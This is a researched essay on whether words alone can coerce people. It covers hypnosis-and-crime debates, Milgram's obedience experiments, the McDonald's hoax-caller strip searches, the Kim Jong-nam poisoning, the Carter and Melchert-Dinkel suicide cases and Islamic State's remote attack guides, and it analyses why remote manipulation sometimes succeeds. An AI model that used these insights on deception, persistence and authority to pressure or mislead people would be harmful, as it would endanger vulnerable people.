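Orne traced the first kind of argument to Gilles de la Tourette, who held that hypnotised people will not violate their basic moral sentiments. Later psychologists replaced "moral sentiments" with "unconscious wishes", but they still identified the wish only after seeing what the person did. Wells's argument had the same fault, because he defined hypnosis partly by its power to compel, so anyone who refused did not count as properly hypnotised.

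Both claims can be tested if researchers take their measurements before making the request. To test Wells's claim, they could measure how deeply people respond to hypnosis on a standard scale. If the highest scorers then refused an objectionable suggestion, Wells could not blame shallow hypnosis without rejecting the scale, though he could still blame the technique unless he had approved it beforehand.

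Orne describes a woman who seemed deeply hypnotised but refused to make a fist, although she did so without hesitation when awake. Adults had often punished her for fist fighting when she was a child. Another excellent subject had privately decided not to relive her childhood under hypnosis, and woke up when the hypnotist suggested it. Both refusals surprised the hypnotists, so the women were probably not just following the hypnotists' cues. These are only clinical anecdotes, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a deeply hypnotised person has to obey.

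Orne's plan to pressure the same people both awake and under hypnosis would test Erickson's claim. If a man refused to steal while awake but stole under hypnosis, it would not matter whether he had a hidden wish to steal.

Repeating a request changes how the subject understands it. Someone asked to smash a valuable vase may at first think it priceless, but by the third request will have realised that the experimenter does not care much about it. Psychiatrists could instead interview people and predict what they would refuse to do, but Orne thought such predictions too unreliable. Even psychiatrists who know a patient well sometimes fail to foresee a suicide attempt.

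He proposed a more convincing deception. A graduate student would run an ordinary-looking hypnosis study for two sessions, then invite each subject to his home in the evening. The student would hypnotise the subject and suggest stealing a doctoral examination from the department chairman's office. He would be due to sit this examination himself, which would give him an obvious selfish motive. He would also tell the subject to forget everything. Simulators would go through the same procedure, believing the student did not know anyone was pretending.

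Orne reasoned that if nearly all the simulators refused or reported the student to the senior researcher, they must have thought the theft was real. If some of the hypnotised subjects then stole the examination, this would be strong evidence that hypnosis can make people do what they would otherwise refuse to do. He thought that equal rates of theft would prove nothing, which is true if most people in both groups stole but not if almost nobody did. If the simulators' refusals showed that the scene was believable, refusals by deeply hypnotised people would seriously weaken Wells's case.

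In 1972 Kline described a doctor who had hypnotised a patient and told her not to eat between meals. When she did, he was furious and suggested that she would kill her dog if she kept disobeying him. According to Kline, she ate between meals again, killed the dog and had a psychotic episode.

Orne thought that the doctor's anger, and perhaps an unspoken threat to stop seeing the patient, could account for what she did even without hypnosis. He was right that nobody knows how she would have responded if the doctor had said the same thing while she was awake. But he also wrote that killing the dog "seems to make sense on a dynamic basis", which could be said of almost anything a disturbed patient did. He criticised Erickson for the same kind of after-the-fact explanation.

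### When a crime looks like self-defence

Watkins argued in 1972 that a hypnotist may not need to overcome a person's conscience if he can change what the person sees. This is the strongest remaining case for coercion by hypnosis. A soldier who would never knowingly attack his own officer might do so if hypnosis made the officer look like an enemy about to kill him. The soldier's morals would be unchanged, but he would be acting on false information.

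A hypnotist might also deceive a person about their circumstances. Orne imagined a hypnotist who convinces a banker that his speculations have failed, that he will certainly go to prison and that only killing himself can save his family, and then hands him a pistol. The banker need not have wanted to die beforehand, so Erickson's explanation would not work.

This argument is also more plausible than the claim that hypnosis makes people obedient. Heap distinguishes a suggestion, which is meant to create an experience, from an order such as "Lift your right arm". Hypnosis might greatly change what people experience without making them more willing to obey orders.

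Orne replied that hypnotised people never entirely lose track of the real world. If a hypnotist suggests that a chair is empty when someone is sitting in it, the subject will normally avoid sitting on that person. He will walk around a chair he says he cannot see, and his body will react to insults from a voice he says he cannot hear. Orne's other example was the woman at the Salpêtrière who stabbed people with rubber daggers but woke when students told her to undress.

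These observations show that hypnotised people keep some knowledge of what is really around them, but not that this knowledge would stop them from committing a crime. Orne himself said that they usually pay no attention to it. Someone aware enough to avoid a chair may still believe that the man in front of him is an enemy.

Orne's reply risks being irrefutable. If Watkins's soldier attacks, one can say that he knew at some level that it was safe, and if he stops, that this knowledge stopped him. To test the idea, a researcher would have to predict when people will stop. If Orne is right, people acting on a false perception should stop more often when the danger is real than when it is staged. Rowland came closest to such a test by telling two people that a rattlesnake was a rope, but only one of them reached for it, so the result supports neither side.

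An ordinary lie, without hypnosis, can make a crime look like self-defence to the person committing it. Suppose a man tells a nervous night guard that an armed intruder has put on a colleague's uniform, and the guard shoots the colleague. Orne left out deceptions that would also work on someone who was awake, because he wanted to know what hypnosis adds. But for the wider question of what words alone can do, such lies may matter more than hallucinations, which only good hypnotic subjects experience.

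### Hypnosis as an excuse

Orne compared hypnosis to a few drinks or a group of friends because people often do in one situation what they would refuse to do in another. His example was a teenager who avoids foolish risks when alone but takes them when friends urge him on. Hypnosis might similarly influence people who are already torn about an act, but have little effect on those who find it repugnant.

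Hypnosis can give the hypnotist an excuse too. Orne pointed out that a hypnotist who believes he controls his subject may ask for things he would not otherwise dare to. The subject, who shares this belief, may feel unable to refuse. The belief can affect what they both do even if it is false.

The clinician B. C. Gindes saw patients use hypnosis as an excuse. Some of them, Murray reports, expected to lose control and thought the hypnotist would be to blame for whatever happened. Gindes compared them to a man who drinks and then makes advances to a woman. If she turns him down, he can say he did not know what he was doing and perhaps claim to have forgotten it. Gindes sometimes told patients beforehand that hypnosis would not take away their will or judgment.

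The best evidence that hypnosis can succeed where ordinary persuasion fails comes from medicine. Some patients lose a symptom after hypnosis, at least temporarily, when other people had failed to persuade them to give it up. Orne accepted this as a real increase in the hypnotist's control. But the patients had come for treatment, so they presumably wanted to get better, and the depth of hypnosis did not seem to be the main reason for success. Faith healers and shrines such as Lourdes produce similar results, so the ceremony and the patient's belief in it may matter more than the trance.

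The comparison with alcohol is plausible, but nobody has shown how strong the effect is. Orne ranked hypnosis below peer pressure without describing any experiment that compared the two. The flag and Bible results give his idea little support. A simulator knows that he is awake, so he cannot tell himself that hypnosis made him do it. If this excuse were important, the hypnotised subjects should have complied more often than the simulators. The excuse might matter more outside a laboratory, where people have no experiment to blame instead.

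Later reviews mostly support Orne's view that hypnotised people are not helpless. Wagstaff (2008), in *Hypnosis and the Law*, reports that most researchers no longer believe hypnosis turns people into automatons, though they still disagree about whether it is an altered state. He cites evidence that motivated people can match hypnotised people in strength, endurance and pain tolerance without being hypnotised. This weakens the belief that hypnosis gives people unusual powers or removes their ability to think, but it does not test their willingness to commit a crime.

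Heap finds no convincing evidence that hypnotised people obey more than others who face the same demands. He allows that theories of dissociation, which hold that parts of the mind can operate separately, might leave room for extreme obedience. He has met hypnotists who insist that they can override a person's will and that researchers who deny this lack skill, a defence Wells used earlier. But even a hypnotist whose subjects always obeyed would have to show that unhypnotised people would refuse the same demands.

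*The Willed Trance* argues that courts should judge whether an act was voluntary by asking whether the person had control over it. It says this test explains why people usually see acts under hypnosis as involuntary better than older theories of volition do. A court using this test would still need evidence that a particular defendant had lost control.

Many people still believe that a hypnotised person is under the hypnotist's control, according to research Wagstaff cites from Britain, Germany, the United States and Australia. Orne feared the effects of this belief, and even Watkins suggested that it might be best for hypnotists not to hold it themselves.

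## Obedience without hypnosis: Milgram's experiments and hoax police calls

The hypnosis researchers used unhypnotised people mainly as a comparison group. In August 1961, a year after Orne and Evans ran their acid experiment in Sydney, the psychologist Stanley Milgram began studying unhypnotised people alone, to find out how much pain an ordinary person would inflict on a stranger because a scientist told him to.

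### The shock machine

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men from around New Haven, including postal clerks, teachers and labourers, for what they believed was a Yale study of memory. Each man drew lots with a mild-mannered accountant who secretly worked for Milgram. Both slips said "Teacher", so the participant always got that role, and the accountant pretended to have drawn "Learner". The experimenter strapped the accountant into a chair in the next room and told both men that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage.

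The teacher read out word pairs and tested the learner on them. For each wrong answer, the teacher had to give a shock, moving up one switch each time. The machine had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, with labels that ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and then "XXX". It gave the learner no shock, though each teacher had felt a real one of 45 volts beforehand. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 and then fell silent.

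When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter could give four standard replies, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." He had no way to punish a refusal, and the teachers could keep their $4.50 whatever they did.

Twenty-six of the 40 went to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Fourteen Yale psychology students had predicted on average that 1.2% would go to the end. Psychiatrists predicted about one in a thousand, according to Milgram, in *The Perils of Obedience*, an article for general readers. (That article gives the result as 25 of 40, which comes from a version where the learner also screamed.)

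Milgram tested whether these men wanted to hurt somebody and only needed an excuse, an objection like the one Erickson raised about hypnosis. He let another 40 people choose the shock level themselves, and the experimenter stressed that they could use any switch they liked. Most stayed at levels where the learner showed no sign of pain or only grunted, and just one went to 450 volts.

No hypnosis experiment had a comparison this good. About 63 to 65% of people gave the maximum shock under orders, compared with 2.5% when free to choose, so the orders raised the rate by roughly 60 percentage points. Both versions used the same laboratory and allowed people to use every switch, so the setting alone does not explain the difference. But the experimenter also told people under orders that the research needed the higher shocks, and the free-choice group had no reason to think so.

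### When the experimenter left the room

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 in which obeying meant going to 450 volts and found that 323 of 740 people (43.6%) did so. Most people therefore refused at some point, and the rate of obedience depended heavily on how the experiment was set up.

| Arrangement | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
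| Someone else presses the switch while the subject reads the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Experimenter in the room, learner mentions heart trouble | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Subject holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter absent, in contact by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
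| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Subject chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

The telephone version is the most relevant to a speaker without a body, such as an AI. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by phone, the number of people who obeyed fell from 26 of 40 to 9 of 40, far too large a drop to be due to chance. Several people who carried on told him they were raising the voltage while they were pressing the lowest switch. When he came back into the room, he could often get people to resume after they had refused.

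Milgram thought people found it hard to defy the experimenter to his face because they did not want to seem rude or arrogant. This fits the cheating, since lying over the phone avoids a confrontation. Milgram wrote that the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, but Haslam and colleagues, who worked from Milgram's archived notes, describe an experimenter who told the subject to carry on alone and left a phone number. If their account is right, people may have obeyed less partly because they heard fewer orders. The recorded instructions produced somewhat more obedience than the telephone, but with 40 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

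Instructions given from a distance still had an effect. Nine of the 40 people who received them went to the highest shock level, compared with one of the 40 who could choose the level themselves, a difference of about 20 percentage points.

Obedience also depended on who was speaking. In one version, the learner himself asked for the shocks to continue while the experimenter said to stop, and all 20 subjects stopped. When two experimenters gave opposite orders, no subject went on past the point where the experimenters disagreed.

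### Later replications

Milgram wrote that researchers in Princeton, Munich, Rome, South Africa and Australia found slightly higher obedience rates than his, including 85% in Munich. Ethical rules later made a full repeat almost impossible, so the psychologist Jerry Burger stopped his version at 150 volts, the level at which Milgram's learner first demanded to be let out. Medical Xpress (2008) reports that 82.5% of Milgram's subjects continued past that point.

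Info Nexus' *The Milgram Obedience Experiment* reports that about 70% of Burger's subjects were willing to continue and calls this comparable to Milgram's baseline. That figure should be compared with the 82.5% of Milgram's subjects who passed 150 volts, rather than the 65% who reached 450, so Burger found somewhat less obedience. Roughly three in four of Milgram's subjects who passed 150 volts went to the end. At that rate, a little over half of Burger's subjects would have done so. A Polish team under Dariusz Doliński found similar obedience in 2017.

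Burger also had some people watch another participant refuse. This had no apparent effect on obedience, according to a passage from his paper that Econlib (2017) quotes, even though the person who refused suffered no consequences. In Milgram's version, two rebels cut obedience to 10%. One dissenter may be too few, or it may matter that Milgram's rebels sat beside the subject and refused during the same session.

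### Whether the subjects believed in the shocks

The implications of Milgram's results for verbal coercion depend on what his subjects thought they were doing. He was confident that nearly all of them believed the shocks were real. On average, they rated the pain of the last shocks at 13.42 on a 14-point scale. Many sweated, stuttered or dug their fingernails into their skin. Fourteen of the first 40 had fits of nervous laughter, and Milgram had to stop one session because a salesman was convulsing.

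Milgram's archive contains evidence against his claims. Researchers listened to recordings of 91 conversations held straight after the sessions and found that most of the obedient subjects justified going on by saying that the learner was not really being harmed, according to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019). *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) presents an analysis by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata that Milgram never published. Murata compared people who fully believed that the learner was in pain with people who did not fully believe this. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, the full believers gave lower shocks on average. If belief made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

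Belief and obedience were related, but it is unclear which influenced the other. Disbelief in the shocks may have made people more willing to obey. But people who had gone up to 450 volts despite the man's screams also had a strong motive, which those who refused did not, to decide afterwards that they had never believed the shocks were real. Both could have happened, and nobody asked the subjects what they believed before they had to choose.

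Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024), in *True believers*, argue that disbelief cannot easily explain how people behaved in these experiments and the many replications, or what they said about them. One of Milgram's follow-up questions supports them to some extent. He asked 26 people who had given the maximum shock how strong a shock they would accept themselves, and only 7 would take 450 volts. People who thought the machine was harmless should have been willing to try it. (They had all felt the 45-volt sample, though, so even someone who suspected that the learner was acting might not have risked it.)

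Much of the disagreement may come from the phrase "not really being harmed". It could mean that the shocks were fake, or that they hurt badly but did no lasting damage, as the experimenter had said. Someone who believed the experimenter could honestly rate the pain at 14 and still say the learner would be fine. That would fit both the pain ratings and most of the recordings, though Murata's data suggest that many people also doubted that the shocks were painful.

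A false belief that the learner was safe does not explain everyone's obedience. Fred Prozi, an unemployed man of about fifty, told the experimenter that he was not going to kill the man in the next room. When the learner stopped answering, Prozi said that something had happened to him and asked the experimenter to check. The experimenter refused. Prozi asked whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility, was told that he did, and went on to 450 volts. Only then did he ask what would happen if the man was dead, and when the experimenter told him to continue, he gave another 450 volts. Part of him may have trusted Yale not to let a man die, the kind of trust that the students in Sydney had described. But he behaved like someone who thought he might be killing a person and could not bring himself to walk out.

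The 26 probably included several kinds of people, and nobody can now say how many there were of each. The 65% is therefore an upper limit on the share who would knowingly do serious harm under these orders, and the true figure could be much lower.

### Obedience or devotion to science

Milgram thought that a person under orders comes to see himself as an instrument of someone else's wishes. The person still cares about doing right, but now takes that to mean doing his job well, and he holds the authority responsible for the result. Prozi's question about responsibility is a good example.

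The main rival theory is "engaged followership". Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*, describes it as people's willingness to do bad things that they see as good because they serve a larger cause, here science. On this view, the subjects helped the experimenter because they shared his aims. Morris Braverman, a social worker who laughed uncontrollably as he gave the shocks, explained that "in the interest of science, one goes through with it". Bruno Batta, a welder who had forced the learner's hand onto the plate, told the experimenter that it had been an honour to help.

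A test would need a situation where the two theories predict different results. The experimenter's fourth reply, that the subject had no choice, was an order that didn't mention science, so it should have worked badly if people were helping a cause. Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician, answered that she was there of her own free will, and she stopped. But the experimenter used this reply only on people who had already resisted the other three, so either theory would predict that it often failed.

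Milgram also moved the experiment to a shabby office in Bridgeport, run by an unknown firm that supposedly did research for industry. Nineteen of 40 subjects obeyed there, compared with 26 of 40 at Yale. The less inspiring cause may have reduced obedience, as one would expect, but a drop of this size could be chance. One Bridgeport subject wrote that while at the controls he had wondered whether these people were legitimate and thought he should have checked with the police or the Better Business Bureau.

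Haslam and colleagues found that explicit direction was among the strongest influences on how far participants went. Only 12% gave the maximum 450-volt shock in versions where nobody ordered them to increase the shocks, compared with 49% in the other versions. This difference is consistent both with Milgram's account and with the idea that participants were trying to help science, since those told that any level would do had no reason to think science needed 450 volts. Recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his four set replies, so it is uncertain which words people were responding to.

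The theories differ on what a speaker outside the laboratory must do to be obeyed. If people respond to authority as such, he only has to sound official, but if they respond to a shared cause, he has to offer one they already care about. Most real authorities do both, as when a policeman asks for help catching a thief.

### The calls to fast-food restaurants

Between 1994 and 2004, a man pretending to be a police officer called McDonald's and other fast-food restaurants in the United States. He persuaded managers, employees and outsiders to strip-search people and sometimes sexually assault them. *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn* (Kentucky Court of Appeals, 2009) reports more than thirty successful calls to McDonald's restaurants alone.

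On 9 April 2004, shortly before 5 p.m., the caller rang the McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky. He told the assistant manager, Donna Summers, that he was investigating a theft by an employee. Summers thought his description fitted Louise Ogborn, who was eighteen and had just agreed to work an extra shift. Summers told Ogborn she could be searched in the office or arrested and searched at the police station, and Ogborn agreed to the office. Over the next hours, on the caller's instructions, Summers took away Ogborn's clothes and phone and kept her there while she protested and asked to leave.

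The caller then wanted a man to guard Ogborn. Jason Bradley, a cook, spoke to him for several minutes, told Summers in strong language that this was unacceptable, and went back to work without calling anyone. At the caller's request, Summers sent for her fiancé, Walter Nix, who did not work there. Nix stayed with Ogborn for nearly two hours and, on the caller's instructions, humiliated, struck and sexually assaulted her. Summers, who looked in only briefly, learned of the assault later. After Nix left, she handed the phone to Tom Simms, a maintenance worker. He and several other employees concluded that the caller was a fraud, and the call ended.

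Nix went to prison on three felony charges. Summers entered an Alford plea to a misdemeanour, which let the court convict her without her admitting guilt. Prosecutors charged David Stewart, a security guard from Florida, with making the call. According to ABC News' *Strip-Search Case Closed?* (2006), he faced 15 years in prison on charges that included impersonating a police officer and soliciting sodomy. A jury acquitted him, and the appeal court treated the caller as unknown in its ruling.

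Ogborn sued McDonald's, and in 2007 a jury awarded her about $1.1 million in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages. The jury also found that the company had failed to warn Summers, and awarded her $1.1 million even though she had been punished for her part in the crime. The appeal court upheld both verdicts but reduced the punitive part of Summers's award from $1 million to $400,000, according to Employment Law Report.

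### Why a voice on the telephone was enough

Experts at the trial agreed that the calls worked because people have a strong instinct to obey perceived authority. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Bradley and Simms heard the same caller and did not obey. It is also hard to reconcile with Milgram's finding that most people defied an experimenter who was not in the room.

The caller succeeded partly because he could keep trying. Nobody knows how many managers hung up on him, because restaurants had little reason to report a call that failed. If he succeeded with one restaurant in ten, thirty successes would have taken about three hundred calls. He also kept trying inside the restaurant, asking for somebody else when Bradley refused. Thirty successes over ten years show that people who will comply are not hard to find, but they are almost no evidence of how an average manager would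 respond.

The caller also had advantages that Milgram's absent experimenter lacked. The company had trained its staff to cooperate with the police. He stayed on the line for hours, and the people in the room, including Ogborn's real supervisors, added their authority to his.

Ogborn's own compliance is not verbal coercion as used here, because she was threatened with arrest. McDonald's argued that she had stayed voluntarily to clear her name. The court said that words alone cannot imprison someone who remains free to leave, but that Ogborn no longer had her clothes, believed the door was locked and had a guard between her and the door.

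Summers is the better example. Nobody threatened her, and there is no sign that she wanted to hurt Ogborn. She believed that a police officer had authorised the search and would otherwise arrest Ogborn. If that belief explains what she did, telling managers about the hoax should have protected them. The court held that the evidence supported the conclusion that proper training or warning would have prevented the hoax from succeeding again. It also found evidence that McDonald's had known about the calls and deliberately kept quiet.

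The jury's finding about what a warning would have done is plausible, though it is not experimental evidence. When Simms and his colleagues recognised the fraud, only their beliefs about the caller changed, and he immediately lost his power over the restaurant.

### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

Summers was wrong about who had authorised the search, but she knew she was searching someone. A speaker can also deceive people about the act itself. On 13 February 2017 two women approached Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport and smeared a liquid on his face. The liquid was the nerve agent VX, and he died on the way to hospital.

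Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said they thought they were filming a prank. According to their lawyers, men posing as producers of video shows had already paid them to play similar tricks on strangers. Four North Korean suspects left Malaysia the same day. Prosecutors argued that the women knew about the poison because both had hurried to wash their hands. But someone who had just handled an oily liquid for a prank would also want to wash it off.

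In 2018 the trial judge ruled that both women had a case to answer. In March 2019 prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah without giving a reason. Huong then pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of causing hurt by dangerous means and was released that May. No court decided whether the women had told the truth.

If the women were deceived, this is the most complete success in the record so far, and also the one that required the least influence over anyone's will. The women had no wish to kill, but they never had to overcome their reluctance because, as far as they knew, nobody was asking them to kill. The plotters needed money, rehearsals and a nerve agent as well as words, but they did not need unusually suggestible women or influence that would last once the women learned the truth.

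### What the false beliefs had to withstand

Most of Milgram's subjects could think the shocks were permitted, useful to science and not really dangerous. Summers thought the search was necessary and the police had authorised it. Aisyah and Huong, by their own account, thought the liquid was harmless. In each case, false beliefs made the act seem much less wrong than it was.

Some of these pictures were harder to maintain than others. Nothing at the airport contradicted the women's belief until it was too late, but Summers had a distressed employee in front of her for hours, and Milgram's subjects heard pounding or screams. In those two cases the speaker had to be available to explain the evidence away, which may be one reason Milgram's experimenter lost so much influence when he left the room. Obedience also fell when subjects were closer to the victim, to 12 of 40 when they had to hold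 the learner's hand down.

However, more evidence of danger did not always reduce obedience. In Milgram's laboratory, 26 of 40 subjects went to the end when the learner mentioned a heart condition, and 25 of 40 did when he didn't. The experimenter repeated that the shocks were not dangerous, and most subjects believed him over the learner. Those who judged the learner's condition for themselves usually still had to defy the experimenter, and many who clearly wanted to stop never did.

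Nix's behavior is the hardest to explain in this way. A man might believe that a police officer can order a search by telephone, but it is hard to see how he could believe that one can order a sexual assault. The appeal court noted that calls to other restaurants had led to similar assaults, so the caller probably did more than happen to find one violent man. Perhaps Nix thought he had to obey, or perhaps the supposed policeman gave him permission for something he was already willing to do, much as Orne thought hypnosis or a few drinks might. To tell which, one would need to know what Nix would have done in that office with no one on the phone.

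## Deaths and attacks directed by phone and text message

The hoax caller in Kentucky had a manager in the room to act for him. In other cases the speaker had only a phone or a keyboard, and the listener was alone. The messages survive in several of these cases, so one can read much of what the speaker said, unlike in the cases of Eyraud, Walter and Nielsen.

### Michelle Carter and Conrad Roy

Conrad Roy, eighteen, died by suicide in Massachusetts in July 2014. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, was seventeen and lived in another town, and they conducted most of their relationship by text message and phone. *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter* (2019), a decision of the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, recounts their exchanges.

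Roy had tried to kill himself several times since 2012, and each time he had broken off the attempt or sought help. Carter at first urged him to get treatment. In June 2014 she asked him to join her at a hospital where she was going for an eating disorder, and he refused. After that she helped him plan his death, told him his family would accept it, scolded him for putting it off and made him promise to go through with it. She also threatened to get him help if he did not.

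On the evening of 12 July, Carter and Roy had two phone calls of more than forty minutes each while, police believe, he was attempting suicide. Nobody recorded the calls, and Carter called no one else while he was dying. Two months later she texted a friend that Roy had become frightened and stopped, and that she had told him to go back.

Prosecutors charged her with involuntary manslaughter, which in Massachusetts means causing a death by wanton or reckless conduct. She argued that words alone could not do this, but in 2016 the state's highest court let the case go ahead. She gave up her right to a jury, and in June 2017 Judge Lawrence Moniz found her guilty. The high court upheld the conviction in February 2019.

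### Why the judge singled out the moment of hesitation

Moniz found that Carter's texts over the previous two weeks were reckless, but that the prosecution had not proved they caused Roy's death. Roy had done his own research, made his own preparations and begun the attempt himself. Moniz said that Roy broke "that chain of self-causation" when he stopped. He attributed what happened next to Carter because she told Roy to go back when she knew how frightened and undecided he was. He also held that she had a duty to help Roy because she had sent him into danger.

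This is a sensible place to look for verbal coercion, because Roy stopped his attempt, was told to continue, and then did. His earlier attempts, which he had stopped and survived, offer only a rough comparison because they had not followed weeks of pressure and a promise. He might also have resumed this attempt after a few minutes without being told to.

Carter wrote that she had told Roy to go back because he would only have tried again the next day. Moniz ruled that this did not matter, and the law agrees, because killing someone who would have died soon anyway is still killing. But whether Roy would have tried again matters a great deal in estimating how much risk her words added. They may have raised his chance of dying that night from low to very high, and his chance of dying within the year by much less.

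In 2016 the high court pointed to three circumstances that could allow Carter's words to overcome Roy's will: the constant pressure she had already put on him, his fragile mental state, and her "virtual presence" on the phone. It reasoned that together these could give her instruction more weight than mere words, so that his return was not an independent act that broke the link between her and his death.

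These are good reasons to think that she influenced him, but they don't give us a way to distinguish a will that was overpowered from one that gave in. Carter's lawyers objected that Moniz had never expressly found that her words coerced Roy. The Supreme Judicial Court replied that his finding on causation included the idea of coercion. That is doubtful, because her words may have been necessary for Roy's death while he was still able to refuse, as with Orne's vandals and their friends.

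The evidence for the instruction is also weaker than the verdict suggests. It rests on Carter's own text message, and she had misled her friends before. Two days before Roy died, she told two of them that he was missing, although she was still in touch with him. The prosecution argued that she wanted their attention. On the night he died, she told friends that he had stopped answering her on the phone, and in the messages the court quotes she did not mention telling him to go back.

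The court answered that the law requires only some evidence, besides a confession, that the crime was real. It found that evidence in the death, the earlier texts and the phone contact. These show that Carter wanted Roy to go through with it and had the chance to tell him so, but they don't show what she said. She probably did say what she admitted to, since it fits how she had been talking to him for weeks and admitting it could only harm her.

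Carter also argued that the conviction violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution by punishing her for speech. The court held that the amendment does not protect speech that is integral to a crime. Manslaughter law forbids recklessly causing death, whether or not the person uses words to do it. The court added that the conviction would survive strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law that restricts speech, because it punished only the pressuring of a vulnerable person until his will to live gave way. The court distinguished this from general debate about suicide and from talking with a dying adult about the end of life.

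The court had few precedents. In a 1961 case a husband had taunted his suicidal wife, but he had also handed her the means to kill herself. In 1816 prosecutors charged a prisoner with murder for urging the condemned man in the next cell to kill himself a few hours before his public execution, and the jury acquitted him. The high court acknowledged in 2016 that it had never before considered a manslaughter indictment based on words alone.

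### Encouraging and assisting in Minnesota

William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota man in his forties, visited online suicide forums posing as a suicidal young nurse. The people he wrote to included Mark Drybrough, an Englishman in his early thirties who died in 2005, and Nadia Kajouji, a nineteen-year-old student in Canada who died in 2008. He led both to believe he would die too.

Minnesota law punished anyone who "advises, encourages, or assists" another person's suicide, and a judge convicted William Melchert-Dinkel of advising and encouraging two suicides. In *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed the convictions and struck "advises" and "encourages" from the law, but kept "assists."

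The state had argued that the Constitution did not protect what he wrote. The court rejected the argument that his words were part of a crime. Suicide is legal in Minnesota, England and Canada, so the only crime was the one the statute created by banning the words themselves, which made the argument circular. The court also found that he had not incited anyone to break the law, and that his lies were not legally fraud because he gained nothing material by them.

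The law could still stand if it was narrowly drawn to protect life. "Assist" passed this test because it means providing what a person needs for the act, which ties the help directly to the death. The court held that someone can assist by speech alone, by instructing a particular person. "Advise" and "encourage" require no such tie, so they could cover a man who tells a friend that he supports the friend's decision, and that statement is an opinion on a matter of public concern.

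One justice agreed with striking the two verbs but dissented on the third. He thought that assisting had to mean a concrete act, since otherwise "assist" would again cover what the court had just removed by striking "advise". This is a strong objection, because the dictionary the majority used defined "advise" as "inform", and to instruct someone is to inform him.

The case went back to the trial judge, who convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting Drybrough's suicide and attempting to assist Kajouji's. In *State of Minnesota vs. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (2015), the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the conviction for Drybrough's suicide because Melchert-Dinkel had given him detailed instructions. It reversed the other conviction because he had mostly given Kajouji comfort and encouragement. His lawyer objected that Drybrough had also received instructions from somebody else and had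 died four days after his last exchange with Melchert-Dinkel. The court replied that assistance need not be the only cause of a death or come immediately before it. In *FEN v State* (2016), the same court again upheld the ban on assisting suicide, this time in the case of an organisation that a jury had convicted.

Massachusetts convicted Carter for her influence over Roy, while Minnesota convicted Melchert-Dinkel for practical help and treated his influence as protected speech. His conviction is therefore not evidence that words can overcome a person's will. The reversal of his conviction in Kajouji's case also does not show that his encouragement had no effect on her, because the court only had to decide whether he had tried to assist.

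The messages are better evidence. Kajouji had a plan before he wrote to her. He repeatedly pressed her to die in a different way, one that he could watch by webcam, but he could not persuade her to change even the method. Drybrough's case is more troubling. In his last message he wrote that he was "just not there yet" and apologised for wasting anyone's time, as if he felt obliged to his new friend to die. He died four days later. The false pact may have shamed him into it, or he may have been swinging between hope and despair for years and reached a low point that week.

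### Islamic State's remote guides

From about 2014, the jihadist group Islamic State used members in Syria and elsewhere to coach supporters in the West through messaging apps. *“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (2018) argues that the group turned to this method because border controls and military pressure had made it harder to send trained fighters home.

Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens (2017), in *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs*, reviewed American court filings and interviewed officials and lawyers. Of 38 plots and attacks inspired by Islamic State in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017, at least eight involved contact with a remote guide. Six other cases, some about travel to join the group, brought the total to 14 cases and 19 people. The share was higher in Europe, where a study cited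 by Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens found online instruction in 19 of 38 plots up to October 2016. Dass (2024), in *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning*, puts the figure for the same period at 16 or more of 38.

Most of the Americans in the court records were already largely radicalised before a guide influenced them. Munir Abdulkader of Ohio set up Twitter accounts to support Islamic State before contacting Junaid Hussain, a British hacker in Syria who became his handler. Emanuel Lutchman of New York found the contact details of another guide, Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, in one of the group's publications. Mohamed Jalloh had already met an Islamic State facilitator in Nigeria. Elton Simpson, who died attacking an event in Texas in 2015, had tried to join a Somali jihadist group in 2009, before Islamic State's rise.

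Abdulkader and Lutchman both wanted to go abroad and join the group, but their guides turned them towards attacks at home. This is the clearest example of the guides' influence in the American records, and it was dangerous. The guides changed where the men would fight, and perhaps whom, but both men were already willing to fight for an organisation known for killing people.

In 2014 Hussain and a colleague asked Abdul Raheem Ali-Skelton of Minnesota, who had been debating with Islamic State members online, to carry out an attack, but he refused. His refusal is on record because a court later convicted him of lying to the authorities about the contact. People who refused and never came to the attention of the police would not appear in these counts.

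Most guided plots also failed. Dass counted 57 between 2014 and 2020, of which 89% failed and about six succeeded. The security services foiled most of the plots before anyone could act, so the failure rate reflects how easily police can intercept online messages, and how inexperienced the recruits were, far more than whether the recruits would have gone through with it. In some cases, people other than the guide also encouraged talk of an attack. All three of Lutchman's supposed accomplices were working for the FBI, and so was the man whom al-Sudani introduced to Jalloh.

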